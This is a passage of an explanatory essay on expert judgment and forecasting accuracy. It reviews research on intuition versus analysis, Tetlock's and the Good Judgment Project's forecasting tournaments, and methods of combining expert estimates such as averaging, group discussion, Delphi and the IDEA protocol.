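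The results were worse for the team's related prediction that engineers would be most accurate when the display suited the quality they were judging, such as a film strip for beauty. The engineers judged beauty most accurately from formulas. The team treated a correlation of −0.18 between suitability and accuracy as weak support for the prediction. But it defined its measure so that a negative correlation means suitable displays went with slightly lower accuracy.

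Dhami and Mumpower (2018), in *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*, cite later experiments in which people did better when their thinking matched the task. They also describe a 1990 study by Blattberg and Hoch, who combined managers' intuition with a statistical model in five business forecasting tasks. The combination repeatedly beat either one alone. Dhami and Mumpower add that researchers have done little work on how people mix intuition and analysis in their own heads, although people may make most important decisions this way.

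People may switch between intuition and analysis within minutes, which makes them hard to compare. An engineer writing a formula, for example, may choose the factors by analysis and then pick a weight because it feels right. In *Moment by Moment Variation*, Hamm (1985) argued for tracking an engineer's thinking as he works instead of giving the whole task a single score.

### Other differences between the methods

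The three methods in the highway study differ in much more than the kind of thinking. The engineers always watched the film strips first and wrote the formulas last. Hammond's team chose this order because earlier research had found that analysis influences later intuitive judgments, but intuition does not influence later analysis. But by the time the engineers wrote their formulas, they had already judged the roads twice and seen the cues on the graphs. This experience may explain part of the formulas' advantage.

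The study also provides little evidence about speed. Engineers averaged 64 seconds on each film strip and 19 seconds on each graph, so they were fastest with the method that the theory places between intuition and analysis. Most engineers took about 51 minutes to write a formula. At 64 seconds each, 40 film strips take about 43 minutes, so the intuitive method was nearly as slow as the analytical one. The formula would have saved time only if the engineers had judged more roads.

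With only 21 engineers, the researchers could not learn much about what would have improved the formulas. They gave three of the engineers extensive guidance, including tutorials on how to combine factors. These three took an average of two hours and 40 minutes and did not do significantly better than the others, but a real benefit could easily go undetected in such a small group.

### Giving reasons for a preference

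Analysis might also make a judgment worse even when the arithmetic is correct. In 1991 Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler had 49 students taste five strawberry jams that trained tasters had already ranked for the magazine *Consumer Reports*. Half of the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam before rating it, while the rest wrote about something unrelated. The average correlation between the students' ratings and the tasters' ranking was 0.55 for those who gave no reasons and 0.11 for those who gave reasons.

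Wilson and Schooler's explanation is that people mention whatever is easy to put into words, which may have little to do with why they like a jam. A student who writes that one jam is lumpy may then lower her rating to match what she wrote, even though the lumps hadn't bothered her.

The students were not experts, however, and the tasters' ranking is a questionable standard because the students may simply have had different tastes. In 1993, Wilson and his colleagues avoided the problem of differing tastes by letting students choose a poster to take home and asking them a few weeks later how satisfied they were with it. Those who had analysed their reasons before choosing were less satisfied.

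The evidence is better for the narrower claim that describing something can interfere with recognising it. In 1990 Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler showed people a video of a bank robbery and asked some of them to describe the robber's face. Those who did were worse at picking him out of a set of photographs. More than 20 laboratories repeated the experiment for a report published in 2014. When people wrote the description shortly before looking at the photographs, as in the original experiment, it lowered the share of correct identifications by about 16 percentage points. When they wrote it straight after the video and saw the photographs later, the drop was about four points.

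Experts may be less vulnerable if they have learned a good vocabulary. In a 1996 study by Joseph Melcher and Schooler, describing a wine made untrained wine drinkers worse at recognising it later, but it did not make trained experts worse. The study was small and tested only one skill, but it suggests that the danger is greatest for people who can perceive more than they can describe, like the neonatal nurses who at first couldn't explain how they detected infections.

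### Does the mind keep working when attention is elsewhere?

In 2006 the Dutch psychologist Ap Dijksterhuis and his colleagues made a much bolder claim in *Science*, that people make better complex decisions if they stop thinking about them. Participants read about four imaginary cars, each with 12 good or bad features. For the next four minutes, some thought about the cars and others solved anagrams. About 60% of the distracted group chose the car with the most good features. Among those who had thought about the cars, the figure was about a quarter, which is what random choice would produce. Thinking did not have this disadvantage when each car had only four features.

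Dijksterhuis argued that unconscious thought can weigh more information than conscious thought can. But the participants who deliberated in his experiments had to do so from memory and for a fixed time. Someone who formed an accurate impression while reading might do best to keep it, even if she did no further unconscious thinking. In 2008 John Payne and his colleagues let people think for only as long as they wanted, and these people chose at least as well as those who were distracted before choosing.

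Later attempts to reproduce the effect gave mixed results. In 2015 Mark Nieuwenstein and his colleagues ran a large replication with 399 participants, under the conditions that earlier research suggested were most favourable to the effect. They found no advantage for the distracted group. In a meta-analysis, they also found that the positive results came from studies with few participants.

Small studies can produce such results by chance. Suppose that half of all participants would choose the best car whatever they did for four minutes. With 20 people in each group, a difference of at least 30 percentage points or so will arise by chance in about one experiment in 20. With 200 in each group, the equivalent difference is only about ten points. If researchers publish the striking results and leave out the others, the literature will show a large effect that doesn't exist.

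Even if the effect had been reliable, we could have learned little from it about experts. The participants had no experience of the imaginary cars and had never received feedback on such choices, so they had no learned patterns to recognise.

### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Intelligence agencies, by contrast, have asked their analysts to follow formal procedures. The best known is analysis of competing hypotheses, which Richards Heuer developed at the CIA. An analyst lists all the plausible explanations across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then marks whether each piece of evidence is consistent with each explanation. She looks for the explanation with the least evidence against it, instead of the one with the most evidence for it. The aim is to reduce confirmation bias, the tendency to look for support for what one already believes.

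In 2018 David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami tested the analysis of competing hypotheses on 50 intelligence analysts. Half had recently learned the technique and used it to estimate probabilities, while the other half worked in their own way. Those who used the technique were better at assessing which information was useful, but their probability estimates were slightly less accurate. In 2019 Dhami, Ian Belton and Mandel found that trained analysts skipped some of the steps, and they found mixed evidence that the technique reduced confirmation bias.

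Karvetski, Mandel and Daniel Irwin ran another experiment in 2020, testing both analysis of competing hypotheses and a procedure that applied Bayes' theorem step by step. Neither improved accuracy. Analysis of competing hypotheses also made people's probabilities less coherent, meaning that they broke basic rules, such as that the chances of all possible explanations must add up to 100%.

The table can mislead an analyst who counts its marks. For example, she might start out thinking that troop movements are equally likely to be an exercise or the start of an attack. Two reports are each twice as likely if an attack is coming, so she marks both as inconsistent with an exercise. A third is nine times as likely if the troops are on exercise, so she marks it as inconsistent with an attack. Counting marks favours an attack, which has one against it while an exercise has two. But if the reports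 are independent, Bayes' theorem gives odds of 9 to 4 for an exercise, a probability of about 69%.

Heuer told analysts to consider how strongly each item separates the explanations, but his technique has no rule for turning the marks into a probability. It also does little to stop analysts from counting one informant's evidence several times.

Doctors who use guided reflection also look for evidence against their first idea, and their diagnoses do improve. The difference may arise because doctors compare their findings with diseases they have studied, while the analysts had to combine uncertain evidence into numbers. The trials do not show that the analysts' technique does serious harm. They involved short exercises and did not test whether a written table helps a colleague find mistakes in an analyst's reasoning. But there is little evidence that an agency would make its probability estimates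 more accurate by adopting the technique.

### How analysis goes wrong

Hogarth (2002), in *Deciding analytically or trusting your intuition*, treats the choice between intuition and analysis as a trade-off. Intuition may be biased, while analysis may fail because people don't know the right rule or misapply it, a risk that grows with the complexity of the problem. Suppose an intuitive estimate is off by 15 on average, and an analysis is exactly right if every step is right but off by 100 if any step is wrong. The analysis has the larger average error once the chance of a mistake exceeds 15%. If each step carries an independent 1% risk of a mistake, that happens at 17 steps. Arguments about AI that split a forecast into many steps carry the same risk.

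Intuition can catch the largest slips. Hogarth imagines a shopper who is told at a supermarket till that her bill is $2,376.53. She hasn't added up the prices, but she expected to pay about $100, based on past bills and how full her trolley is. She doesn't know the exact total, but she knows the bill is wrong. An engineer could use a rough estimate in the same way before trusting his formula. The check works only if his intuition is reasonable and the slip is large, so it would miss an error of 10%.

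The wrong model is harder to detect, because every step of the arithmetic may be correct. The *Highway Capacity Manual* multiplies a basic capacity of 2,000 vehicles an hour by one factor for the width of the road and another for trucks and hills. If each factor halves the capacity, the answer is 500. An engineer who remembers the two reductions but subtracts 1,000 for each will get zero. Checking the subtraction won't reveal the error, so he needs to compare the formula's answers with roads whose capacity is known. That kind of check is impossible for a question with no past outcomes.

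An analysis can also leave out something that the expert notices but can't easily describe. A loan officer who must justify every point of a score in writing may ignore her feeling that a firm's accounts look odd, and score the firm on its debts and sales alone. The bank can keep this information by asking her to rate her overall impression before she writes any reasons, then adding that rating to the score.

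## Does deliberation improve forecasts of world events?

Forecasters trying to predict whether a government will fall this year have few comparable cases from which to build a formula, but they can study the country at length. Philip Tetlock spent about 20 years testing how well such experts forecast. He asked 284 people from politics, universities, business and journalism to predict events in and outside their own fields. By 2003 he had analysed more than 82,000 predictions, according to WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*.

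Tetlock usually offered three possible outcomes, and the experts divided ten points among them. *Expert Political judgment* (Collins) gives the example of whether economic growth would be below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or higher. Other questions concerned events up to five years ahead from 1988, such as whether apartheid would end peacefully or a coup would remove Mikhail Gorbachev. According to *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015), the experts often struggled to beat simple statistical rules, or even chance.

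### Foxes and hedgehogs

The experts' politics made little difference to their accuracy, but their style of thinking mattered. Tetlock borrowed the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's distinction between hedgehogs, who explain as much as possible with one big theory, and foxes, who combine many small ideas and change the mixture from case to case. Overcoming Bias' *Foxes vs Hedgehogs* lists scores from Tetlock's book, on a scale where higher is better.

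| Forecaster or rule | Score |
|---|---|
| Formal statistical models | 0.07 |
| Assume the recent trend in each case will continue (cautious version) | 0.035 |
| Foxes | 0.015 |
| Random guessing | −0.01 |
| Hedgehogs | −0.025 |
| Use base rates from the recent past (broad version) | −0.045 |

One of the simple rules did worse than the hedgehogs. The statistical models beat everyone, although Cato Unbound points out that the experts worked alone, which is far from the best way to forecast.

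Tetlock compared how experts think rather than how much they think, and hedgehogs can deliberate at length. In earlier research, he found that experts who were keen to reach firm conclusions accepted imagined alternative histories that supported their theories and rejected those that did not. Such experts may use extra time to defend their first answer.

The difference between foxes and hedgehogs was much weaker in Tetlock's later research. When Mellers and colleagues asked volunteer forecasters which animal they resembled, the answers correlated only 0.09 with their forecasting errors. A single question is a crude measure, so this does not refute the earlier finding, but asking people whether they are foxes is a poor way to choose forecasters.

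The experts' accuracy also fell towards chance for events five years away, and more careful thought can't supply information that doesn't yet exist. Kokotajlo quotes Tetlock's admission that nobody has shown they can predict politics or economics ten years ahead, "beyond the excruciatingly obvious".

### The Good Judgment Project

Five university groups entered the 2011–2015 tournament run by IARPA, the US intelligence research agency. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the winning group, the Good Judgment Project. Its volunteers estimated, for example, the probability that Silvio Berlusconi would stop being Italy's prime minister before January 2012. The questions stayed open for about 100 days on average, and forecasters could revise their answers as often as they liked.

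The project also experimented on its own forecasters by randomly assigning them to different kinds of training and ways of working, as Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) describe in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*. Some took a 45-minute course on probability that taught them to look for similar past events, average several estimates and watch for errors such as overconfidence. Others learned to imagine alternative scenarios, and a control group had no training.

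Some volunteers worked alone, some worked alone but could see the spread of other people's forecasts, and others worked in teams of up to 25 that exchanged news and arguments on a website. The table gives average Brier scores in the first year for questions that were open for at least a month. These scores run from 0 to 2, and lower is better.

| Way of working | First week, no training | First week, probability training | Last week, no training | Last week, probability training |
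|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Alone, seeing others' forecasts | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| In a team | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.19 |

Forecasters chose which questions to answer, so raw averages could mislead if one group picked easier questions. The researchers therefore compared each person's score with other people's scores on the same question. Training and teamwork still improved accuracy, even after the researchers also adjusted for how early people started forecasting and how often they revised their forecasts.

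Random assignment determined who took the course and who joined a team, so these differences are good evidence of cause and effect. But they do not isolate the effect of deliberation, because team members also had one another's help and extra lessons on working together. People who only saw other forecasts also did better than those who saw none, and they may not have thought any harder.

### Training without more time

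The course gives a clearer test of whether the way people think affects accuracy, apart from how long they take. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) followed the course for four years, during which the researchers revised it but kept it under an hour. The course improved the Brier scores of people working alone by 6% to 12%, depending on the year.

In the fourth year, trained forecasters reported spending 3.7 hours a week on forecasting and writing explanations, and untrained ones reported 4.1 hours, a difference that was not statistically significant. The trained group was more accurate without spending noticeably more time. Similarly, guided reflection improves doctors' diagnoses, but telling doctors to slow down does not.

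Chang and colleagues also asked trained forecasters which parts of the course they had used for each forecast. Forecasts based on comparison classes, meaning groups of similar past events, had the best average score, 0.17, compared with 0.37 for forecasts by trained people who named no part of the course. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because people chose when to use each technique. For example, a question about whether a central bank will raise interest rates has obvious precedents and may also be easier to answer.

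Practice alone did not clearly make forecasters more accurate. Mellers and colleagues suggest that two years of questions and regular scores allowed people to learn by doing, but Chang and colleagues found that returning forecasters were not significantly more accurate than new ones. In the second year, untrained veterans and untrained newcomers had the same average score, 0.39. Karelaia and Hogarth likewise found no evidence that being told the outcomes is enough to help people, whereas the course told forecasters directly what to look for.

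### Superforecasters

After the first year, the project put its 60 best performers, the top 2%, into five elite teams and called them superforecasters. Their lead then grew, whereas it should have shrunk if luck had produced their success. In the second year, their average score (lower is better) was 0.25 in the first week of a question and 0.07 in the last, compared with 0.40 and 0.16 for ordinary trained teams. According to Kokotajlo, about 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, and they predicted events 300 days away more accurately than regular forecasters predicted events 100 days away.

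Members of the elite teams put in much more effort, making an average of 7.8 forecasts on each question, while members of regular teams made 1.6. But the project had selected these people for their accuracy and put all of them in elite teams. Without a group of equally good forecasters who worked alone, we cannot tell how much of their advantage came from talent, effort or working together.

### Did people who thought longer do better?

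Mellers and colleagues (2015) studied what accurate forecasters had in common. Their sample was 743 people who took part in both of the first two years, made at least 30 predictions and were not in the elite teams. There were 199 questions, and the average Brier score was 0.30, compared with 0.53 for giving every possible answer the same probability.

Differences in skill among the forecasters lasted. After the first 25 questions closed, the researchers identified the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters, and a clear gap remained between the two groups for the rest of the tournament.

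The table shows how several factors were correlated with Brier scores. Negative correlations mean greater accuracy.

| Factor | Correlation with Brier score |
|---|---|
| Number of forecasts per question | −0.49 |
| Deliberation time | −0.30 |
| Being in a team | −0.30 |
| Probability training | −0.17 |

Mellers and colleagues defined deliberation time as the time a forecaster spent viewing a question before answering. They recorded it only in the second year, took logarithms so that a few very long times would not dominate, and averaged the results for each person. The paper's text gives the average as 3.60 minutes, but a table lists it as 3.6 seconds, so the actual length is unclear. Viewing time is also only a rough measure of thought, because it includes breaks taken with the page open and excludes reading done elsewhere.

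Forecasters chose how long to deliberate, so the correlation of −0.30 may just reflect diligence. Those who deliberated longer also tended to answer fewer questions, and they may have picked questions they knew something about. When the researchers controlled for intelligence, political knowledge, training, teamwork and other behaviour, the standardised effect of deliberation time shrank from −0.30 to −0.13.

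Team members spent longer on questions, and since the researchers had assigned people to teams at random, teamwork probably caused this. Mellers and colleagues estimated that some of the teams' advantage came from the extra time. But a conscientious person may respond to being on a team by both taking longer and checking more sources, in which case the estimate would wrongly attribute the benefit of those sources to the extra time. To find out how much the time itself helps, a tournament would have to assign some people two minutes per question and others an hour.

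### Frequent revisions

The larger correlation, with the number of forecasts per question, arises partly because people who update more often use newer information. Suppose two people give a 30% chance that a treaty will be signed within 100 days. On day 50, the negotiations collapse. One forecaster lowers her estimate to 5%, while the other never returns to the question. If no treaty is signed, he scores 0.18 on every day. She scores 0.18 for the first half and 0.005 for the second, an average of about 0.09. Her score is better because she updated after the collapse, and she may be no better at reasoning than he is.

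The tournament data fit this explanation. When Mellers and colleagues looked only at people's first forecasts on each question, the advantage of frequent updating disappeared, but accuracy was still associated with deliberation time.

The size of revisions is more informative about skill. In *Small steps to accuracy* (2020), Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues analysed more than 400,000 forecasts from the tournament's four years. The most accurate forecasters made frequent, small changes, while the least accurate tended to re-enter their old number or make rare, large changes. Those who made small changes were more accurate because their initial forecasts were better, which left them less to correct. Moving one point at a time would not help someone who started at 80% when the evidence supported 20%.

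Scientific American reported that forecasters randomly assigned to training in the tournament revised their forecasts more often and in smaller steps than untrained forecasters.

### Bias, information and noise

Training and teamwork could make people more accurate by correcting a consistent error, giving them more relevant information or making their answers less erratic. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) presents a statistical model to separate these effects.

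They explain the idea with two tosses of a fair coin. Forecasters must give the probability that both land heads, which is 25% before anyone sees a toss. The table adds each forecaster's average Brier score over many rounds. It uses the same 0-to-1 scale as Satopää and colleagues, which gives scores half as large as the scale used above.

| Forecaster | Forecasts | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Knows only that the coin is fair | Always 25% | 0.188 |
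| Sees the first toss (information) | 0% or 50% | 0.125 |
| Wrongly thinks heads has a 60% chance (bias) | Always 36% | 0.200 |
| Sees an unrelated toss and thinks it counts (noise) | 0% or 50% | 0.250 |

The forecaster who sees the first toss gives each answer as often as the one who sees an unrelated toss. Showing that the first has information and the second has noise requires comparing their forecasts with the outcomes over many rounds.

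For real events, the model imagines adding up every past and future signal that bears on the question, such as troop movements or a leader's illness. Call the total Z\*. The event happens if Z\* is above zero. A forecaster forms her own impression of the total, Z, from the signals she notices and the irrelevant ones she mistakes for evidence. Then:

- Bias = average of Z − average of Z\*
- Information = covariance of Z with Z\*
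- Noise = variance of Z − covariance of Z with Z\*

Covariance measures how much two quantities rise and fall together. Satopää and colleagues scale Z\* so that information runs from 0, for a forecaster who knows nothing useful, to 1, for one who knows everything. Variation in a forecaster's impressions that is unrelated to the truth counts as noise.

The team fitted the model to yes-or-no questions from the tournament, using forecasts made 30 days before each question closed. To divide an improvement among the three parts, they changed one part at a time from the weaker group's value to the stronger group's. The result depends on the order of the changes, so they averaged the results over all six orders. The table shows how much changing each part reduced the weaker group's Brier score.

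| Comparison | Less bias | More information | Less noise | Noise reduction as a share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, for people working alone | 0.8% | 0.0% | 6.2% | 89% |
| Training, for people in teams | 0.9% | 1.3% | 10.0% | 82% |
| Teams instead of working alone, untrained | 3.7% | 2.0% | 8.3% | 59% |
| Teams instead of working alone, trained | 6.0% | 3.8% | 8.1% | 45% |
| Superforecasters instead of trained teams | 10.0% | 6.4% | 16.9% | 51% |

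Less noise accounted for about half of the gain from teamwork and about half of the superforecasters' lead. It accounted for more than four-fifths of the gain from training, even though the researchers had designed the course to correct biases. Satopää and colleagues suspect that the training gave people a finer sense of what probabilities mean. A forecaster who thinks of 90% and 95% as odds of 9 to 1 and 19 to 1 will be less likely to use them interchangeably.

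The result for superforecasters calls for more caution. The project chose them for their low errors, so erratic forecasters were unlikely to qualify. The model also classifies overconfidence as noise, though many psychologists would call it a bias. Some of the measured noise could be a pattern that the model's equations fail to capture, although the team recovered the true values fairly well when they tested the model on simulated data.

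### How much room for improvement there was

*Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* reports that the forecasters were overconfident by only 3% on average, and by 1% if they had both training and a team. But a simple benchmark is harder to beat than readers might expect from these figures.

Satopää and colleagues estimated that only about 19% of their questions ended in a change from the status quo. Someone who had answered 19% every time would have scored about 0.15 on the 0-to-1 scale. Untrained people working alone scored 0.21, trained people working alone 0.19, and trained teams 0.14. Most groups overestimated the probability of change, and all of them were noisy. No forecaster could have known the 19% in advance, so the comparison is a little unfair. Still, it suggests that the untrained forecasters would have done better by using a reliable base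 rate than they did by studying each case. Superforecasters scored 0.08, so they clearly knew something about individual cases.

In the last ten days before a question closed, the superforecasters pushed their forecasts too close to zero. Satopää and colleagues think the superforecasters may have been trying to win. An extreme forecast earns a slightly better score nearly every time, and a competitor may risk an occasional very bad score for a chance at first place.

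### Better forecasts without new insight

A forecaster can reduce noise without learning anything about the world. Suppose she faces many questions about whether a ceasefire will collapse within three months, and 20% of such ceasefires do. Her estimates are right on average, but depending on her mood and the morning's headlines she says either 5% or 35%. Her average score on the 0-to-1 scale is

0.2 × 0.8 + 0.15² = 0.1825

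She could make a separate estimate a few days later and average the two. If her moods on the two days are unrelated, the average will be 5% a quarter of the time, 20% half of the time and 35% a quarter of the time. This halves the penalty for noise and improves her score to about 0.171.

She could also adopt a fixed procedure, such as always starting from the same list of past ceasefires. If the list is imperfect and leads her to say 25% every time, her score is 0.16 + 0.05² = 0.1625. She is now biased, which she wasn't before, but more accurate, because a steady error of five points adds less to her score than swings of 15 points. But if she had real insight into particular ceasefires, giving them all the same number would discard it. She would then do better to start from the list and make limited adjustments.

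### One question, step by step

According to Kokotajlo's summary of Tetlock, superforecasters break a question into parts where that helps, start from how often similar events have happened, adjust cautiously for the details of the case, look for other points of view and combine the results. A question from the tournament's first year shows both the method and its risks. On 1 September 2011, forecasters had to estimate the chance of a deadly clash involving government forces in the South or East China Sea by the end of December.

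1. **Base rate.** Such clashes occurred in about 20% of four-month periods, and the best forecasters started near that figure.
2. **Adjustment.** Suppose a forecaster reads that coastguards have stepped up their patrols of disputed fishing grounds. She raises her estimate to 24%.
3. **Another estimate.** She then sets that number aside and splits the question. She gives a deadly fishing dispute a 12% chance and a deadly naval clash 5%. If the two are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.88 × 0.95, or about 16%. She averages this with her 24% and enters 20%.
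4. **Update.** Each quiet week leaves less time for a clash. If the risk is steady, the remaining chance is 1 − 0.8^t, where t is the fraction of the four months still to come. She lowers her forecast to 11% at the end of October and 5% at the end of November, unless the news gives her a reason not to.

The invented numbers in the middle steps follow the same pattern as the real forecasts, which started at about 20% and gradually fell. On 11 December, a Chinese fisherman caught working illegally in South Korean waters stabbed a South Korean coastguard officer to death. Trained teams had an average Brier score of 1.44 on this question, on the 0-to-2 scale, which was worse than the 1.31 for untrained people working alone.

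A steady forecast of 15% would have earned the same score as the teams, and a steady forecast of 19% the same score as the untrained individuals. The teams scored worse because they had given the clash a lower probability. But if clashes occur in one such period out of five, a forecaster who lowers her estimate as time runs out will score badly in the period with a clash and gain a little in each of the other four.

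## How should the judgments of several experts be combined?

Members of the tournament's teams argued with one another, but each entered a separate forecast. A bank or a government usually needs one number. Combining several people's estimates into one is called aggregation, and the simplest method is to average them.

### What averaging removes

Suppose that loan officers estimate what percentage of a debt the bank would recover if a firm failed. Their estimates are too high, with a bias of 5 points, and their noise has a standard deviation of 10 points. The expected squared error for one officer is 5² + 10² = 125. For the average of n officers whose scatter is independent, it is

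expected squared error = bias² + noise² / n

With ten officers, this gives 25 + 100/10 = 35. With a hundred, it gives 26, and it can never fall below 25, because the officers all share the same bias.

The formula also shows that averaging many quick answers can replace analysis that only reduces a judge's noise, but not analysis that corrects a bias all the quick answers share. Suppose an officer spends a day on the file. If this reduces her noise to 4 points but leaves her bias at 5, her expected squared error is 25 + 16 = 41, which is higher than that of the average of ten quick colleagues' answers. If the work also cuts her bias to 2 points, her expected squared error is 4 + 16 = 20. No number of quick answers can match that, because averaging them leaves the shared bias of 5 points, which alone contributes 25.

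Officers can also share some of their noise. If they have all read the same gloomy headline, they will tend to be wrong in the same direction that day. With a correlation of 0.3 between any two officers' errors, the noise part for ten officers is 100 × (0.3 + 0.7/10) = 37 instead of 10. It stays above 30 no matter how many officers the bank asks.

Real crowds have shared biases. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) asked 144 students in Zurich six factual questions, such as the length of the border between Switzerland and Italy. Even when they averaged the first answers in the way that best suited the data, the result was too low on all six questions, by 12% to 55%. In *Crowd control*, Jayles, Sire and Kurvers (2021) report that people generally underestimate large quantities, and that showing them other people's randomly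 chosen estimates does not correct this.

### Which average to use

One Zurich question was about the population density of Switzerland, which was 184 people per square kilometre. The ordinary average of the students' answers was 2,644, because a few people gave enormous numbers. The median, or middle answer, was 130, and the geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the answers and converts the result back, was 132. When experts might be wrong by a factor of ten, the median or the geometric mean is usually safer than the ordinary average.

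Noise in probability estimates tends to pull their average towards 50%, because someone who should say 95% can be only 5 points too high but 95 points too low. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, measured this in the forecasting tournament. Averaging the probabilities of untrained people who worked alone reduced noise, which improved their Brier score by about 0.07 (on the 0-to-1 scale). But it also added bias and lost information, which worsened the score by about 0.02.

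Averaging loses information when experts know different things. Suppose half of all similar firms repay their loans. One officer visits the factory, another telephones the suppliers, and each concludes that this firm has an 80% chance of repaying. Each has found evidence that raises the odds of repayment from even to 4 to 1. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, together they raise the odds to 16 to 1, or about 94%, but the average of the two forecasts is still 80%. If both officers had read the same file, 80% would be right. The bank therefore needs to know where its officers got their information before it chooses how to combine their forecasts. In the tournament data, a method that pushed the average away from 50% did best overall, but it lost its advantage when nearly all the forecasters were teammates who had already shared what they knew.

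### Discussion that helps

Discussion makes people's estimates more alike, and many researchers have worried that this spoils the average. Their worry comes from rearranging the first section's formula for mean squared error:

squared error of the average = average squared error − variance of the estimates

Discussion makes the experts' average estimate worse only if it moves that average away from the truth. Suppose four experts say 40, 50, 50 and 60 when the truth is 40. If they talk and all settle on 50, the variance of their estimates falls to zero and their average squared error falls by the same amount, but the average is still off by 10. Becker, Guilbeault and Smith (2021) make this point in *The Crowd Classification Problem*, against the common view that less diversity must make a group's estimate worse.

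Group discussion made the average answer more accurate in a large experiment at a public event in Buenos Aires. Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017), in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, gave 5,180 people 20 seconds to answer each of eight general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. People then formed groups of five and had one minute per question to agree on answers to four of them. The average of four groups' answers had 49% less error than the average of 1,400 people's first answers.

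A second chance to think does not explain the gain, because averages for the questions people had not discussed improved by less than 3%. The groups' answers were also less biased than the averages of their members' first answers. However, the gain in accuracy depended on combining several separate groups, as the answers of one or two groups were no more accurate than the average of their own members' first estimates. An organisation with 20 experts could copy this design by splitting them into four groups that discuss the question separately.

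The audience members were not experts, and the comparison used only four questions. But Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano-Charreau and colleagues found the same pattern in online chatrooms (*Collective problem decomposition drives the wisdom of deliberative crowds*, 2025) and then tested what made the discussions useful. They told 30 groups to combine their first estimates in any way they liked, and the other 30 to break each question into parts. For example, a group could estimate the height of the Eiffel Tower by guessing how many storeys a building that tall would have and multiplying by the height of a storey. The groups that broke the questions down were somewhat more accurate (p = 0.04). In another experiment, people improved more when they used this technique in a group than alone.

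Discussion works best when someone can prove that an answer is right. Mercier and Claidière (2021), in *Does discussion make crowds any wiser?*, gave a version of the bat-and-ball puzzle to visitors at a French science festival. After people talked to their neighbours, the share of correct answers rose from 41% to 91%. Discussion helped less with two factual questions. It brought the average answer closer to the true number of lifts in the Empire State Building, but made no consistent difference to the average for the number of goals at the 2010 football World Cup. Forecasting next year's events is more like answering these factual questions, since none of the experts can prove the answer.

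### Discussion that spreads errors

In the Zurich experiment, students answered each question five times without talking to each other. For some questions, they saw the other students' estimates between rounds. Their estimates then converged and individuals became more confident, but the group as a whole did not become significantly more accurate. Someone who saw only the final round could mistake the students' agreement for evidence that they were right.

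One person can also dominate an open discussion. Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát (2020), in *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence*, put 4,000 people into groups of 20. Half of the groups chatted freely for three minutes, and the others only exchanged numerical estimates. The people who wrote the most messages pulled their groups towards their own first estimates, but they were hardly more accurate than anyone else.

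If influence has little to do with accuracy, the effect of discussion depends on where the first estimates lie. Suppose five people say 60, 70, 80, 90 and 300, which averages 120. If the truth is 100, four of the five are on the correct side of the average, meaning the same side as the truth, and whoever talks most will probably move the average in the right direction. If the truth is 200, only the person who said 300 is on the correct side. In the experiment, chatting improved the group's average in 69% of cases where most members were on the correct side, but in only 40% of the others. A committee can't use this rule to decide whether to talk, since nobody knows the truth beforehand, but it can reduce the risk by giving every member an equal chance to speak.

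Voting after a discussion is riskier than averaging. Becker, Guilbeault and Smith imagine a ten-person team choosing between buying software for $100,000 and building it. Building would be cheaper, but the team's average estimate of the building cost is $132,500, and six members vote to buy. After discussion, the average falls to $120,000, which is closer to the true cost. But two members whose estimates were below $100,000 have moved above it, so eight now vote to buy, and the larger majority makes the wrong decision look safer.

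### Why first estimates should be private

Experts should write down their own estimates before they hear anyone else's. In experiments on pairs of people, *The Contingent Wisdom of Dyads* (Minson, Mueller and Larrick, 2017) found that discussion made joint answers less accurate than simple averaging when the partners had not first made independent estimates. These pairs considered too narrow a range of answers. When partners made independent estimates first, discussion helped them catch very large errors and did no harm on questions where such errors were impossible.

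Suppose the first officer to speak at a loan meeting says "about 80%". A colleague who would have said 40% may now say 65%, and the next speaker hears what sound like two independent opinions in favour of the firm. If the officers had written down their estimates before speaking, the bank would have seen that they disagreed by 40 points and could have found out whether one of them knew something the other didn't.

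### Delphi

Delphi, developed at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s, lets experts learn from one another without meeting. A coordinator sends every expert the same questions, collects the answers, and sends back a summary, such as the median and the range, often with anonymous reasons from experts whose answers were far from the rest. The experts revise their answers, and after two or more rounds the coordinator combines the final ones, usually with equal weights. *BARD* (2020), a paper on a related technique, explains that working at a distance reduces the undue influence of powerful or dogmatic members.

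In an early test of Delphi that Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer published in 1963, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs an enemy would need to cut American arms production by a given amount. Their answers ranged from 50 to 5,000 in the first round and from 167 to 360 by the fifth. The experiment showed that Delphi produces agreement, but it couldn't show whether the estimates became more accurate, because nobody could check the answer.

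Later studies used questions with known answers. In a 1999 review, Gene Rowe and George Wright counted 12 studies in which Delphi was more accurate than an average of independent estimates, two in which it was less accurate, and two ties. Delphi was more accurate than ordinary meetings in five studies and less accurate in one, with two ties. These counts ignore the size of the differences, and the studies used many versions of Delphi, often with students as the experts.

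Exchanging numbers alone may achieve little, because an expert who sees that others disagree with her, but not why, can only guess whether they know something she doesn't. Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát's numbers-only groups followed a basic form of Delphi with four revisions, and their averages improved in only 45 of 100 trials. When the researchers reanalysed earlier experiments of the same kind, the figure was 61%.

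### The IDEA protocol

Mark Burgman and his colleagues in Australia developed the IDEA protocol, which adds a discussion among the experts to Delphi's private rounds. The name stands for its four steps.

1. Investigate: each expert studies the question and privately writes down the lowest and highest plausible values, her best estimate, and how confident she is that the truth lies within her range.
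2. Discuss: a facilitator shows the group everyone's answers without names. The experts compare evidence, look for reasons why the estimates might be wrong and check that they have understood the question in the same way. They do not have to agree.
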